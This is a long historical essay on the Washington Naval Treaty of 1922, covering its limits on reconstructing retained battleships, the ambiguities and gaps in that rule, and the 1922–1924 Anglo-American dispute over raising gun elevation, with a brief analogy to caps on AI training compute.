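# Limits on rebuilding and upgrading existing capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty

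## What the Washington treaty limited, and why old battleships still mattered

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force on 17 August 1923. It halted a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns at sea. Each navy could keep certain named ships, had to scrap most of the others, and could lay down almost no new ones for ten years. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept, but with a few exceptions they could not alter its side armour or main guns.

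A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. A training cap, a rule that forbids or limits the training of AI models above a stated amount of computation, would stop developers from making the largest new models but leave them the models they had already trained. The cap's effect would depend partly on how much developers could still improve those older models.

### The building race of 1916 to 1921

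Battleships and battlecruisers carried guns of similar size, but a battlecruiser gave up some armour for speed. Naval planners counted both when they compared fleets. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) describes how the General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the American Secretary of the Navy, treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power.

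In 1916 the United States adopted a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. In 1920 Japan's parliament authorised the ships for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 Britain was planning four new ships of about 43,000 tons each. All three governments had reasons to want to avoid completing these programmes. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* cites economic and political pressure at home in each country, with some Americans wanting to spend the money on other projects and Japanese moderates fearing the burden on their economy.

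Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the naval building competition stop at once. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that governments could not regulate the competition while it continued, because "one program inevitably leads to another". He offered to scrap fifteen American ships under construction, some of them more than 80 per cent complete, although the United States had spent over $330 million on its unfinished capital ships. The Spectator (1921) put the total that Britain, America and Japan would give up at 66 ships, counting both old ships and those in the abandoned programmes.

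According to Braisted, the US Navy's General Board had proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese, but Hughes settled on about half those levels. Japanese naval doctrine called for a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted about 60 per cent because he expected Japan to lose a building race against American industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

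### The 1922 bargain

The final text, which HM Stationery Office published as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), listed the capital ships each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship not on their lists, whether it was in service or under construction. Within six months the owner had to remove the guns, the ammunition, the fire-control instruments and either the side armour or the main engines. It had eighteen months to finish disposing of the ship, usually by breaking it up or sinking it. The treaty allowed some exceptions, such as letting each country convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers.

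| Power | Capital ships retained in 1922 | Total tonnage | Ceiling for later replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18: Maryland, California, Tennessee, Idaho, New Mexico, Mississippi, Arizona, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Nevada, New York, Texas, Arkansas, Wyoming, Florida, Utah, North Dakota, Delaware | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22: Royal Sovereign, Royal Oak, Revenge, Resolution, Ramillies, Malaya, Valiant, Barham, Queen Elizabeth, Warspite, Benbow, Emperor of India, Iron Duke, Marlborough, Hood, Renown, Repulse, Tiger, Thunderer, King George V, Ajax, Centurion | 580,450 | 525,000 |
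| Japan | 10: Mutsu, Nagato, Hyuga, Ise, Yamashiro, Fuso, Kirishima, Haruna, Hiei, Kongo | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10: Bretagne, Lorraine, Provence, Paris, France, Jean Bart, Courbet, Condorcet, Diderot, Voltaire | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10: Andrea Doria, Caio Duilio, Conte di Cavour, Giulio Cesare, Leonardo da Vinci, Dante Alighieri, Roma, Napoli, Vittorio Emanuele, Regina Elena | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 |

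The totals for France and Italy are in metric tons. Every other figure is in the English ton of 2,240 pounds, which is slightly heavier.

Two of these fleets were still due to change. Japan had insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a new ship with 16-inch guns that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and the United States and Britain received concessions in exchange. The United States could finish two more ships with 16-inch guns if it then scrapped the North Dakota and Delaware, which would bring its total to 525,850 tons. Britain could build two new battleships, the Nelson and the Rodney, and would scrap four older ships once they were complete, leaving it with 20 ships and 558,950 tons.

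The treaty's long-term ceilings, shown in the last column of the table, were in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The ceilings are exact multiples of 35,000 tons, so the treaty's replacement tables end in 1942 with fifteen new ships each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan.

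A navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and lay down the successor three years before that. A building holiday overrode this rule. Apart from the Nelson and Rodney, the three largest navies could not lay down any capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921. Under the original schedule, the United States, Britain and Japan would have laid down their first replacements in 1931 and put them into service in 1934. France and Italy could start in 1927 because the war had left their navies in an unusual condition.

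### Tonnage, armour and guns

A ship's displacement is its weight, measured by the water it pushes aside. Displacement changes with the load on board, so the treaty defined standard displacement as the ship's weight with the full crew, ammunition and stores it would carry in war, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers.

Only ships completed after the treaty had to use that measure. Existing ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so the tonnages in the table are not strictly comparable. Braisted recounts that at a naval conference in Geneva in 1927, the British delegates revealed that they had counted in "legend tons", a different measure, and that their capital ships actually totalled about 604,000 tons. That was some 45,000 tons above the treaty's figure, and it moved the ratio of the three largest fleets closer to 6:5:3.

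Battleships had both side and deck armour. The side armour, or belt, consisted of vertical plates along the hull, while the deck armour lay flat. Ships built in the years before the First World War had far more side armour than deck armour. On the British Iron Duke class, completed in 1914, the belt was 12 inches thick and the decks at most 2.5 inches. This suited a fight at short range, where a shell flies almost level and hits the side of the ship. At long range a shell climbs high and comes down steeply, so it may clear the belt and strike the thin deck. Gunnery officers called this plunging fire.

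A gun's calibre is the diameter of its bore, and a larger calibre fires a heavier shell. Its elevation is the greatest angle to which its barrel can be raised, which determines how far it can shoot. If one navy increased its guns' elevation, their shells would travel further and fall more steeply, so rival ships would need thicker deck armour. The United States and Britain spent much of the 1920s arguing over whether the treaty allowed navies to increase elevation.

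Designers protected ships against torpedoes with a bulge, or blister, a long compartment fixed to the outside of the hull below the waterline. A torpedo explodes against the bulge instead of the hull itself. The air-filled outer part ruptures and floods, while water in the inner part absorbs some of the shock and catches fragments. Cross-walls keep the flooding from spreading along the bulge.

### What the war and the bombing tests had shown

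Many of the ships on the treaty's lists were designed around 1910. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes that they had little protection against air or underwater attack, and that the Battle of Jutland in effect divided ships designed before 1916 from those designed afterwards. Jutland, fought in 1916, was the only major engagement between the British and German battle fleets. The negotiators made the same division in their replacement tables for the United States, Britain and Japan, which label every retained ship "pre-Jutland" or "post-Jutland". Once the four permitted new ships were in service, 40 of the 48 ships in those three fleets would still be pre-Jutland.

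Three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland, and their crews made up more than half of the 6,094 British dead. Naval designers took this as a warning about thin decks and exposed magazines, but design was only part of the cause. To fire faster, British crews had stacked bags of cordite, an unstable propellant, in the passages below the guns, and later inspections of the wrecks support the view that this helped destroy the ships.

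The threat of torpedoes also made deck armor more important because it encouraged fighting at longer range, where more of the enemy's shells would arrive from above. A torpedo at 30 knots could cover 10,000 yards in about ten minutes. Partly for this reason, Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet at Jutland, had increased the range at which he planned to open fire each year.

Aircraft had done very little damage to large warships during the war. In *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, Alfred Johnson, who commanded the American Atlantic Fleet's air force, gives the example of the German battlecruiser Goeben. The ship lay aground near the Dardanelles for six days while enemy aircraft dropped about 270 bombs, probably small ones. Three or four hit it, and it then steamed away at 15 knots.

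In June and July 1921, a few months before the Washington conference, American airmen bombed several former German warships off the coast of Virginia. The largest was the battleship Ostfriesland. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, reported that no direct hit in the tests went through an armoured deck. The damage to the Ostfriesland came mainly from bombs that missed. A bomb that explodes under water close to a ship acts like a mine of the same size. After the first day's attacks, several of the Ostfriesland's compartments were leaking. On the second day the airmen dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit her, but three burst close enough to damage the hull extensively, and she sank 22 minutes after the first of them fell.

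Johnson had a side in the navy's public quarrel with Brigadier General William Mitchell of the Army Air Service, who wanted an independent air force and claimed that aircraft could sink battleships. Both sides could use the test results. The target lay at anchor in good weather, with no crew to pump out water or fire back, and the aircraft flew low. But the aircraft sank every ship they attacked with live bombs. The intact decks proved little about future attacks, because the navy never carried out the planned trial of special armour-piercing bombs. A bomb dropped from a greater height strikes faster and can penetrate more armour. By Johnson's figures, a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would strike at about 500 feet per second, while one dropped from 30,000 feet or more could reach about 1,100. Thin decks would therefore become more vulnerable as aircraft improved.

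In August 1921, the US Joint Army and Navy Board reported that the battleship remained "the backbone of the fleet", a phrase quoted by the defence news site 19FortyFive. The board also conceded that the aeroplane had added to the dangers battleships faced, as the submarine, the destroyer and the mine had earlier. An admiral who accepted both statements would want bulges and thicker decks on his older ships, and these were the additions the treaty allowed.

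### Why the holiday made old ships the whole battle line

Before 1922 a navy could update its battleships as guns and engines improved, or replace them. The building holiday stopped the three largest navies from replacing theirs. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the holiday to the end of 1936, longer than the Washington negotiators had planned, and cut the British, American and Japanese fleets to fifteen, fifteen and nine capital ships. For about fourteen years Britain could add only the Nelson and Rodney to its battle line, the United States only the two ships it had been allowed to finish, and Japan none.

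Much of the naval rivalry moved to smaller ships after the treaty. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and Braisted counts thirteen of this largest type under construction for the British Empire by 1927. Even the General Board, which valued these cruisers highly, ranked them second to the capital ship. A navy that wanted more strength in capital ships had to improve the ones it already owned.

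In its 1925 advice to the Secretary of the Navy, the General Board judged the American battle line inferior to the British in gun range, speed and numbers, with eighteen ships against twenty. The treaty ruled out a nineteenth American ship, but the guns of the existing eighteen could perhaps be made to shoot further. The board opposed extending the building holiday. It also opposed discussing limits on improvements to existing ships, because it feared another quarrel like the one already under way with Britain over gun elevation.

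## The text of the rebuilding rule, its exceptions and its gaps

The rule on improving existing battleships is one paragraph of the treaty, Section I(d) of Part 3 in Chapter II. Its wording differs only in spelling between the official American print, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922) in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, and the British one from HM Stationery Office.

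The negotiators put the paragraph on rebuilding among the rules for replacing old ships. Salmond (1922), the judge who signed the treaty for New Zealand, told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the limits on rebuilding were meant to prevent evasion of the limits on new ships. Without limits on rebuilding, a navy could have kept an old battleship's hull, replaced nearly everything else, and ended up with something close to a new ship.

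### The wording, phrase by phrase

The rebuilding rule opens by barring navies from reconstructing a retained capital ship or aircraft carrier "except for the purpose of providing means of defence against air and submarine attack". The treaty's part on definitions does not define "reconstructed", so the text does not show where ordinary repair ends and reconstruction begins. The mention of carriers later mattered for the American ships Lexington and Saratoga, though it seems incidental.

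The conference had failed to limit aircraft and submarines. According to the Press Association's *Naval Holiday*, a cable sent from Washington on 9 January 1922, the committee on naval limitation resolved that effective limits on the number or characteristics of aircraft were impracticable. Salmond records that a British proposal to abolish the submarine failed and that the treaty left navies free to build as many submarines as they liked. A country that could not replace its battleships would therefore have to sail them among growing numbers of aircraft and submarines. Salmond thought the treaty open to criticism for holding back the battleship while leaving aircraft free to develop.

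The next sentence permits "bulge or blister or anti-air attack deck protection". A bulge works as well against a destroyer's torpedo as against a submarine's, and deck armour that stops a bomb also helps against a shell falling steeply at long range. A navy could therefore prepare its ships for a gun battle while keeping to the permitted purpose.

The same sentence limits "the increase of displacement thus effected" to 3,000 tons for each ship. The word "thus" seems to cover bulges and decks together, but in Salmond's summary the 3,000 tons applies to the bulge, and deck armour is a separate permission with no limit. The exception for France and Italy, later in the paragraph, fits his reading because it refers to "the limits allowed for bulge", but the grammar of the main sentence weighs against it. Under his reading, a navy could have put 3,000 tons into bulges and then added as much deck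 armour as the ship could carry.

The last sentence forbids "alterations in side armour" and changes "in calibre, number or general type of mounting of main armament". A navy could not replace 12-inch guns with 14-inch ones, or add or remove a turret. The words about mounting would presumably also stop it from replacing two-gun turrets with three-gun ones. It is less clear whether they forbid smaller changes to the machinery inside a turret, because a mounting can be altered in many ways and still be of the same "general type".

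### Where the rule came from

The rule's purpose is easier to establish than its origin. In his account of the rule, Salmond does not say which delegation proposed it or explain the figure of 3,000 tons. Osprey Publishing attributes the permission for limited rebuilding to Britain and the United States, both anxious to protect their older ships. This makes a British or American origin likely but does not identify the proposer. The figure may have started as an estimate of the weight of a bulge and a thicker deck, though this is a guess.

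The conference's records are most likely to contain an answer. USNWC (1921), a volume in the US Naval War College's international law series, contains the minutes of 21 meetings of the committee on naval limitation. The American government printed the subcommittees' proceedings separately in the 747-page Conference on the Limitation of Armament (1922).

### The exceptions for France, Italy and the Renown

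France and Italy could "increase their armour protection and the calibre of the guns now carried", up to 16 inches. "Armour protection" is a general term, so it included the side armour that other navies could not alter. But the two countries had to stay "within the limits allowed for bulge", so any weight they added in guns and side armour counted towards the same 3,000 tons as their protection against bombs and torpedoes.

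For France and Italy, the treaty lifts the ban on larger calibres but not the ban on changing the number of guns or the general type of mounting. Salmond overstated this exception when he told his government that the ban on altering side armour and big guns did not apply to either country at all. A bigger gun is heavier, recoils harder and may not fit the old mounting, so a navy using the exception could easily come into conflict with the remaining limits. Italy faced this problem when it used the exception in the 1930s.

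The exception was in the draft treaty by 9 January 1922, four weeks before the signing. The Press Association reported that France and Italy would be able to recondition their capital ships and arm them with 16-inch guns. In the same sentence, it reported that they would be allowed to build new ships in 1927 and 1929. It also reported that France was demanding to start building before the ten-year holiday ended. The negotiators may have treated early building and heavier rebuilding as a single concession to the two weaker fleets.

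The ships' age would have been a good reason for such a concession. Osprey Publishing points out that France and Italy had completed all their surviving capital ships before Jutland, and these would soon be outdated beside the newer British and American ones. But Osprey does not claim that this was the negotiators' reason, and the treaty gives none. Age would not explain why the exception excluded Japan, the United States and Britain, which also kept many pre-Jutland ships, unless the negotiators considered each fleet as a whole.

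The British exception covered only the battlecruiser Renown. Britain had begun a major reconstruction of the ship before the conference and then suspended it. The work included both side and deck armour, so the new rule would have left the ship half finished. The treaty let Britain complete "the alterations to armour that have already been commenced", which excluded any later design changes. Unlike the French and Italian exception, this one does not mention the tonnage limit, so it is unclear whether the Renown's new armour counted towards the ship's 3,000 tons.

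### Two ways to read the ban

The paragraph allows two readings, which give opposite answers on whether much of the work a navy might want to do is legal. In the purpose reading, the opening words govern the whole paragraph, so any reconstruction that does not serve defence against aircraft or submarines is illegal, and the last sentence bans some changes even during a legal rebuild. In the list reading, the last sentence lists every forbidden change, and a navy may make any other.

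The rule's opening words favour the purpose reading, since they forbid all reconstruction and then allow one kind. Salmond's explanation also supports it. New engines could bring an old ship closer to the standard of a new one, and the rule was supposed to stop navies from getting new ships by rebuilding old ones.

Even if the opening words rule out every other purpose, the last sentence still has a use. A navy might remove a turret to free weight for deck armour, or extend the belt downwards to resist torpedoes. Both changes would serve the permitted purpose, and only the last sentence would prevent them. This weakens a possible objection from defenders of the list reading, who could say that the negotiators had no need to ban bigger guns again because bigger guns do not protect a ship from bombs or torpedoes.

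The French and Italian exception is better evidence for the list reading. The negotiators attached it to the last sentence, and it allows larger guns, which are no defence against submarines. If the opening words banned every change without a defensive purpose, the exception would allow something the same paragraph still prohibited. Either the negotiators thought the last sentence was what banned changes to guns, or they meant the exception to override the opening words as well and did not say so.

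Other parts of the treaty can support either side. The rules for scrapping ships mention fire control, boilers, main engines and the machinery that works the gun mountings. The negotiators clearly knew how to refer to these parts, so a lawyer could argue that they left them out of the rebuilding rule on purpose.

Comparing the treaty's articles can also support a much stricter reading of the rebuilding rule. Article XIX, which froze the building of bases in the Pacific, expressly allowed "such repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment as is customary". The rebuilding rule contains no similar permission. If that omission were also deliberate, navies could not have replaced a worn-out boiler or kept their ships running for twenty years. "Reconstructed" must therefore mean something more than repair. The Japanese navy later used separate words for the two, *kaizo* for a modernisation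 and *kaiso* for a customary refit, but the treaty did not distinguish them, and the United States and Britain argued for years about which category changes to gun elevation belonged to.

### What the rule left out

The paragraph contains nothing about engines, boilers, fuel, speed, hull length, gun elevation, fire control, or secondary and anti-aircraft guns. The table shows what each reading implies for these and for the changes the text does cover. Under the purpose reading, a change is illegal only if the work is large enough to count as reconstruction.

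| Change | In the text? | Purpose reading | List reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulges and deck armour | Yes, up to 3,000 tons | Legal | Legal |
| Side armour | Yes, banned | Illegal | Illegal |
| Calibre, number or general type of mounting of main guns | Yes, banned | Illegal | Illegal |
| Main gun elevation | No | Illegal if reconstruction | Legal, unless it changes the general type of mounting |
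| Engines and boilers | No | Illegal if reconstruction, unless needed for defence | Legal |
| Fuel type and capacity | No | Illegal if reconstruction, unless needed for defence | Legal |
| Longer hull | No | Illegal, unless needed for defence | Legal |
| Fire control for the main guns | No | Illegal if reconstruction | Legal |
| Secondary guns | No | Illegal if reconstruction, unless needed for defence | Legal |
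| Anti-aircraft guns | No | Legal | Legal |

*The table leaves aside the exceptions for France, Italy and the Renown.*

The list of permitted means cannot have been complete, because it covered bulges and deck armour but left out anti-aircraft guns, an obvious defence against air attack. It would have made little sense to let a navy thicken a ship's deck against bombs but forbid it to add guns against bombers. Yet once a navy could use means outside the list, it could look for defensive reasons for other changes as well.

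The most useful gap in the rule concerned engines. A bulge makes the hull wider and heavier, which tends to slow the ship. A navy could argue that it needed new engines to recover the lost speed, or that a faster ship could more easily avoid torpedoes. Osprey Publishing's account of the Japanese fleet implies a stricter rule. It says the first rebuilding of the Kongo class kept to the treaty, with more protection, less speed and a propulsion system that "had to be left as it was". The treaty's wording does not clearly require navies to leave propulsion unchanged.

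Several of the omitted changes could also improve a ship while using little of the 3,000 tons of added displacement, the only measurable limit in the rule. A longer hull generally needs less power to reach the same high speed. Oil holds more energy than the same weight of coal, so an oil-burning ship can steam further on a given weight of fuel. Better fire control lets the same guns hit more often.

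### How much 3,000 tons was worth

The allowance was 3,000 tons for every ship, so it was proportionally larger for small ships than for big ones. For the Hood, the largest ship on the lists at 41,200 tons, it was 7.3 per cent of the tonnage given in the treaty.

| Ship | Country | Treaty tonnage | Allowance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | British Empire | 41,200 | 7.3% |
| Nagato | Japan | 33,800 | 8.9% |
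| Maryland | United States | 32,600 | 9.2% |
| Kongo | Japan | 27,500 | 10.9% |
| Royal Sovereign | British Empire | 25,750 | 11.7% |
| Conte di Cavour | Italy | 22,500 (metric) | 13.5% |
| Florida | United States | 21,825 | 13.7% |
| Regina Elena | Italy | 12,600 (metric) | 24.2% |

The calculation for the Italian ships uses 3,048 tons, the treaty's metric equivalent of the allowance. The Japanese figures are slightly uncertain because an online copy of the American print labels Japan's tonnages as metric, while the British print does not. If they were metric, the shares would rise to 9.0 per cent for the Nagato and 11.1 per cent for the Kongo.

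The allowance was large when added up across a whole fleet. If every ship had used all of it, Britain's 20 ships would have gained a total of 60,000 tons, the weight of about 1.7 new battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. The 18 American ships would have gained 54,000 tons. Japan, France and Italy had ten ships each and would each have gained 30,000 tons, although neither France nor Italy had much reason to spend money on its smallest and oldest ships.

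The weight added in rebuilding did not count against the tonnage ceilings, which Article IV set for replacement ships only. The limit of 35,000 tons for a single ship did not clearly apply either, because Article V covers ships that a country acquires or constructs and does not mention reconstruction. With the full allowance, the Maryland would have reached 35,600 tons and the Nagato 36,800, both above the limit for a new ship.

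### An increase from what starting point?

Checking a limit on added weight requires knowing the ship's weight before and after the work, measured in the same way. The treaty did not provide this, because completed ships kept their old national ratings while new ones used standard displacement. The rebuilding rule added to the problem by limiting the increase in "displacement", whereas the limits on new ships specify "standard displacement".

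A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a navy rates a battleship at 30,000 tons, including 1,000 tons of fuel. It then adds 4,000 tons of armour and bulges, which is 1,000 more than the treaty allows. If it now reports the ship's standard displacement, which excludes fuel, the figure is 33,000 tons. The increase appears to be exactly 3,000 tons, which is within the limit.

The error could also make a navy that obeyed the rule appear to have broken it. Suppose a ship's old rating was 27,500 tons but its true standard displacement was 29,000. After a legal addition of 3,000 tons, its standard displacement would be 32,000 tons. A rival relying only on the treaty's list would calculate an increase of 4,500 tons.

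Britain's use of legend tons understated the displacement of its 20 ships by an average of about 2,250 tons each, or three-quarters of the rebuilding allowance.

The text also does not settle whether a navy could offset new weight by removing old weight. If it removed 1,000 tons of machinery and added 4,000 tons of deck armour, the ship would be only 3,000 tons heavier, but the armour alone would exceed the limit. "The increase of displacement thus effected" could refer to either the net increase or the weight of the armour. The answer mattered most to a navy that wanted to install lighter engines, since it would decide whether the navy could use the weight saved for protection.

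### No duty to report, no inspectors and no court

The treaty required governments to exchange information only about new ships. Under Section I(b), a country replacing a ship had to tell the others the old ship's name and the dates on which the government authorised the replacement and work on the new keel began. The country also had to report the new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draft, at the start and on completion. Article XVI imposed a similar duty on a country that built a warship for a navy outside the treaty.

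Other governments could use the dimensions to check the declared tonnage. A naval architect can estimate the volume of water a ship displaces, and so its weight, by multiplying its length, beam and draft and correcting for the shape of the hull. The same check would have worked on a rebuilt ship, whose beam and draft change when the yard adds a bulge. But no country had to announce that it was rebuilding a ship, describe the work or report the new dimensions. Other governments had to learn what they could from published budgets, naval attachés and the press.

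The treaty also gave no one the right to inspect a ship or a dockyard. It set up no commission to interpret the rules and no tribunal to decide whether a country had broken them. A government that suspected a violation could send a diplomatic protest, and the accused government could answer with its own reading of the text.

The nearest thing to a procedure was Article XXI, which provided for conferences in two situations. If a country believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security, it could ask the other four to meet and reconsider the treaty. The United States also had to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty's first eight years in force, to consider changes that "possible technical and scientific developments" might make necessary. The treaty came into force in August 1923, so this second conference was not due until after August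 1931.

Article XXI allowed governments to amend the treaty but did not provide a way to settle disputes about it. A country could have used it to propose a clearer rule on engines or gun elevation, but any amendment required "mutual agreement", so a government that benefited from an unclear phrase could refuse to change it. According to Osprey Publishing, the governments loosened the rule informally at the London conference of 1930, agreeing that navies could modernise their older battleships more extensively than the Washington negotiators had envisaged.

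The treaty also gave a country no way to leave early if it thought a rival was cheating. Article XXII let a country at war suspend most of its obligations if the war affected its naval security. In peacetime, Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice to end it. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five, so a government that left over a rival's rebuilt battleships would also have lost the limits on that rival's new ones.

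## The Anglo-American dispute over gun elevation, 1922 to 1928

The treaty did not mention gun elevation, and soon after signing it Britain and the United States disagreed about whether it allowed navies to elevate their guns further. In November 1922 the US Navy's General Board recommended increasing the maximum elevation of the guns on the older American battleships to 30 degrees. It cited a Naval War College study that rated the British battle fleet 30 per cent stronger than the American one, mainly because Britain had more ships and its guns had a longer average range. In March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to begin the work on thirteen ships, but in the summer of 1927 their guns could still elevate to only 15 degrees.

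### How much range the change would add

If there were no air, gravity alone would bring a shell down. A shell that leaves the gun at speed v and angle θ rises at v sin θ, so gravity, g, returns it to its starting height after 2v sin θ/g seconds. In that time it moves forward at v cos θ. Multiplying the forward speed by the time gives the range:

R = v² sin(2θ)/g

Without drag, a shell's range is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is its muzzle velocity and θ is the gun's elevation. The American 14-inch gun had a muzzle velocity of about 2,600 feet per second. With g at 32.2 feet per second squared, its drag-free range would be about 35,000 yards at 15 degrees and 60,600 yards at 30 degrees. Raising a gun from 15 to 30 degrees therefore multiplies its drag-free range by 1.73, whatever the muzzle velocity. Raising it further to 45 degrees would add only another 15 per cent.

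Air resistance makes real ranges much shorter, but it changes the ratio less. Hansard (1923), the record of debates in the British Parliament, puts the range of the 14-inch gun at 21,000 yards at 15 degrees. The Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S.A. Sea Power* (1927) reports that in January 1927 a committee of the US House of Representatives expected the Oklahoma and the Nevada, which carried this gun, to reach about 34,000 yards after the change. If the committee assumed an elevation of 30 degrees, the real ratio was about 1.62.

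The Admiralty gave the House of Commons these figures for both fleets in May 1923. The American figures were those it understood to be correct.

| Gun | Greatest elevation | Range in yards |
|---|---|---|
| American 16-inch | 30° | 34,500 |
| American 14-inch | 15° | 21,000 |
| American 12-inch, longer barrel | 15° | 24,500 |
| American 12-inch, shorter barrel | 15° | 22,000 |
| British 15-inch, higher mounting | 30° | 30,300 |
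| British 15-inch, lower mounting | 20° | 24,300 |
| British 13.5-inch | 20° | 23,800 |

Most British guns could already elevate to 20 degrees, so a rule that let every navy increase gun elevation would have helped the United States more than Britain. By these figures, going from 20 to 30 degrees added 25 per cent to the range of a British 15-inch gun, while going from 15 to 30 would add about 62 per cent to the range of the American 14-inch.

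The figures also show that neither fleet outranged the other at every distance. Every ship on both sides could fire at ranges up to 21,000 yards. Between 21,000 and about 24,000 yards, all the British ships could fire but many of the older American ones could not. Beyond 24,500 yards, the United States had the advantage, with five new ships whose guns elevated to 30 degrees, while Britain had only the battlecruiser Hood.

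### How aircraft made the extra range usable

A longer range is of little use if gunners cannot see where their shells land. Ships found the range by firing a salvo, watching whether the splashes rose short of the target or beyond it, and correcting the next salvo. A lookout 120 feet above the water has a horizon about 26,000 yards away. Beyond that, he cannot see the enemy ship's waterline or the foot of each splash. Even at shorter distances, he sees the sea at such a shallow angle that he can hardly tell a shell that falls 300 yards short from one that hits.

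An observer in an aircraft could see from above how far the splashes were from the target and radio corrections to the firing ship. Gunners needed those corrections more at long range because the target had longer to move. Without air resistance, the American 14-inch shell would take about 80 seconds to land when fired at 30 degrees, and a ship steaming at 20 knots covers some 900 yards in that time.

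According to the Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics was asking for greater gun elevation in 1922 because aerial spotting had made long-range fire more accurate. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, a lecture at the Army War College, Captain Schofield (1923) said that ships could fire effectively at more than 30,000 yards with the help of an aircraft. The designers of the thirteen older American battleships had not seriously considered fire at such ranges, so those ships' guns reached only about 20,000 yards. In an action that opened at extreme range, only the other five of the eighteen American ships could fire. Schofield estimated that greater elevation would increase the fleet's effectiveness beyond 20,000 yards by 200 per cent.

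Schofield was asking another service to support the navy's budget, and his estimate assumed that the spotting aircraft could fly and stay in contact with the ships. But the basic argument was sound. Guns limited to 15 degrees of elevation had been adequate when nobody could see beyond their range, but observers in aircraft now could.

Sights could also limit gun range. The British 13.5-inch gun could elevate to 20 degrees, but its original sights worked only to slightly over 15 degrees, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. A navy could therefore increase the gun range of such a ship by changing the sights without altering the mounting.

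### The false report that Britain had raised its guns

The American navy had good reasons to want longer range, but it persuaded Congress partly with a claim about Britain that turned out to be false. On 29 December 1922 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes gave a speech about the treaty at New Haven. He said that Britain had fitted bulges to a considerable number of its capital ships, increased the elevation of their turret guns and changed the loading arrangements to match (Hokitika Guardian, 1923, *Naval Gun Elevations*). On 22 January 1923 Secretary of the Navy Edwin Denby told the House Naval Affairs Committee that Britain had raised its guns to 30 degrees since the treaty, while American guns remained at 15.

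Congress approved the $6.5 million on 4 March. The next day the British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, told Hughes that Britain had not changed the elevation of any capital ship's guns since the ship first entered service. He added that the American naval attaché in London had known since 5 January that the reports of alterations were untrue.

Hughes publicly corrected himself on 20 March. The New Zealand Herald's *Limitation of Navies* (1923) reports his explanation that he had relied on specific information from the Navy Department, which the department had believed to be correct. He also passed on a British assurance that the ships had received no extra deck armour since the treaty. The British did not deny fitting bulges, which the treaty allowed.

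If Geddes was right about the attaché, an American officer had the correct information seventeen days before Denby testified. Navy officials told reporters that they had not tried to deceive Congress and had informed the committee chairmen as soon as they learned of the mistake. That does not explain why Denby did not receive the attaché's information, or why he preferred another report if he did. The officials also did not explain where the story came from. An observer might have mistaken new sights on the older British ships for a change to the guns, but this is only a guess.

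Work on existing ships was neither reported nor inspected, so such a mistake was easy to make. The United States learned the truth because Britain volunteered the information and Hughes chose to believe it.

The U.S. Navy's estimate of Britain's advantage in range shrank each time it was given. If all the British 15-inch guns could have elevated to 30 degrees, they would have outranged the American 14-inch guns by more than 9,000 yards. After the correction, a navy official told reporters that the British advantage was 3,000 yards. He compared the shortest-ranged ships in each fleet, which left out the five American ships that could outrange almost every British ship. In January 1925 Denby's successor, Curtis Wilbur, put the gap at about 1,500 yards.

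Denby still wanted the work done, but he gave up the authority he already had to do it. In a 1923 press statement, the Navy Department acknowledged that the reports it had given Congress were exaggerated, though made in good faith. It promised not to spend the money on gun elevation until Congress again directed it to, and said that President Warren Harding approved. Harding was by then dealing with a dispute inside his government. According to the Press' *American Navy* (1923), the Navy Department still insisted on altering the thirteen ships, while Hughes feared that other countries would follow, defeating the spirit of the treaty.

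### Britain's objections and the question of fuel

In March 1923 Geddes had denied the story about British ships and also appealed to the State Department not to alter the American guns. The British government then seems to have thought the matter closed. On 2 May Commander Eyres-Monsell, who spoke for the Admiralty in the Commons, said that the Americans had "abandoned the idea" on Britain's assurance that it would not raise its own guns. In fact, Denby had only postponed the work.

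Another MP, Commander Bellairs, said on 7 May that both America and Japan had voted large sums to increase the elevation of their guns, and he asked the government to approach them before a new rivalry started (Hansard, 1923). The government answered that it did not plan to.

In June, according to *Gun Elevations*, a cable report from Washington, American naval officers repeated that the guns' elevation should be increased, preferably after a conference with the other treaty powers to clear up the British objections. No such conference took place. By December the navy was asking for the $6.5 million again. *United States Navy* (1923), a report from London, described surprise among British sailors and disagreement among lawyers about what the treaty allowed.

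Britain objected again in February 1924, when H. G. Chilton, who was running its Washington embassy, wrote to Hughes. Britain argued that increasing the guns' elevation required such extensive changes to the mountings and turrets that it amounted to reconstruction, which the treaty prohibited.

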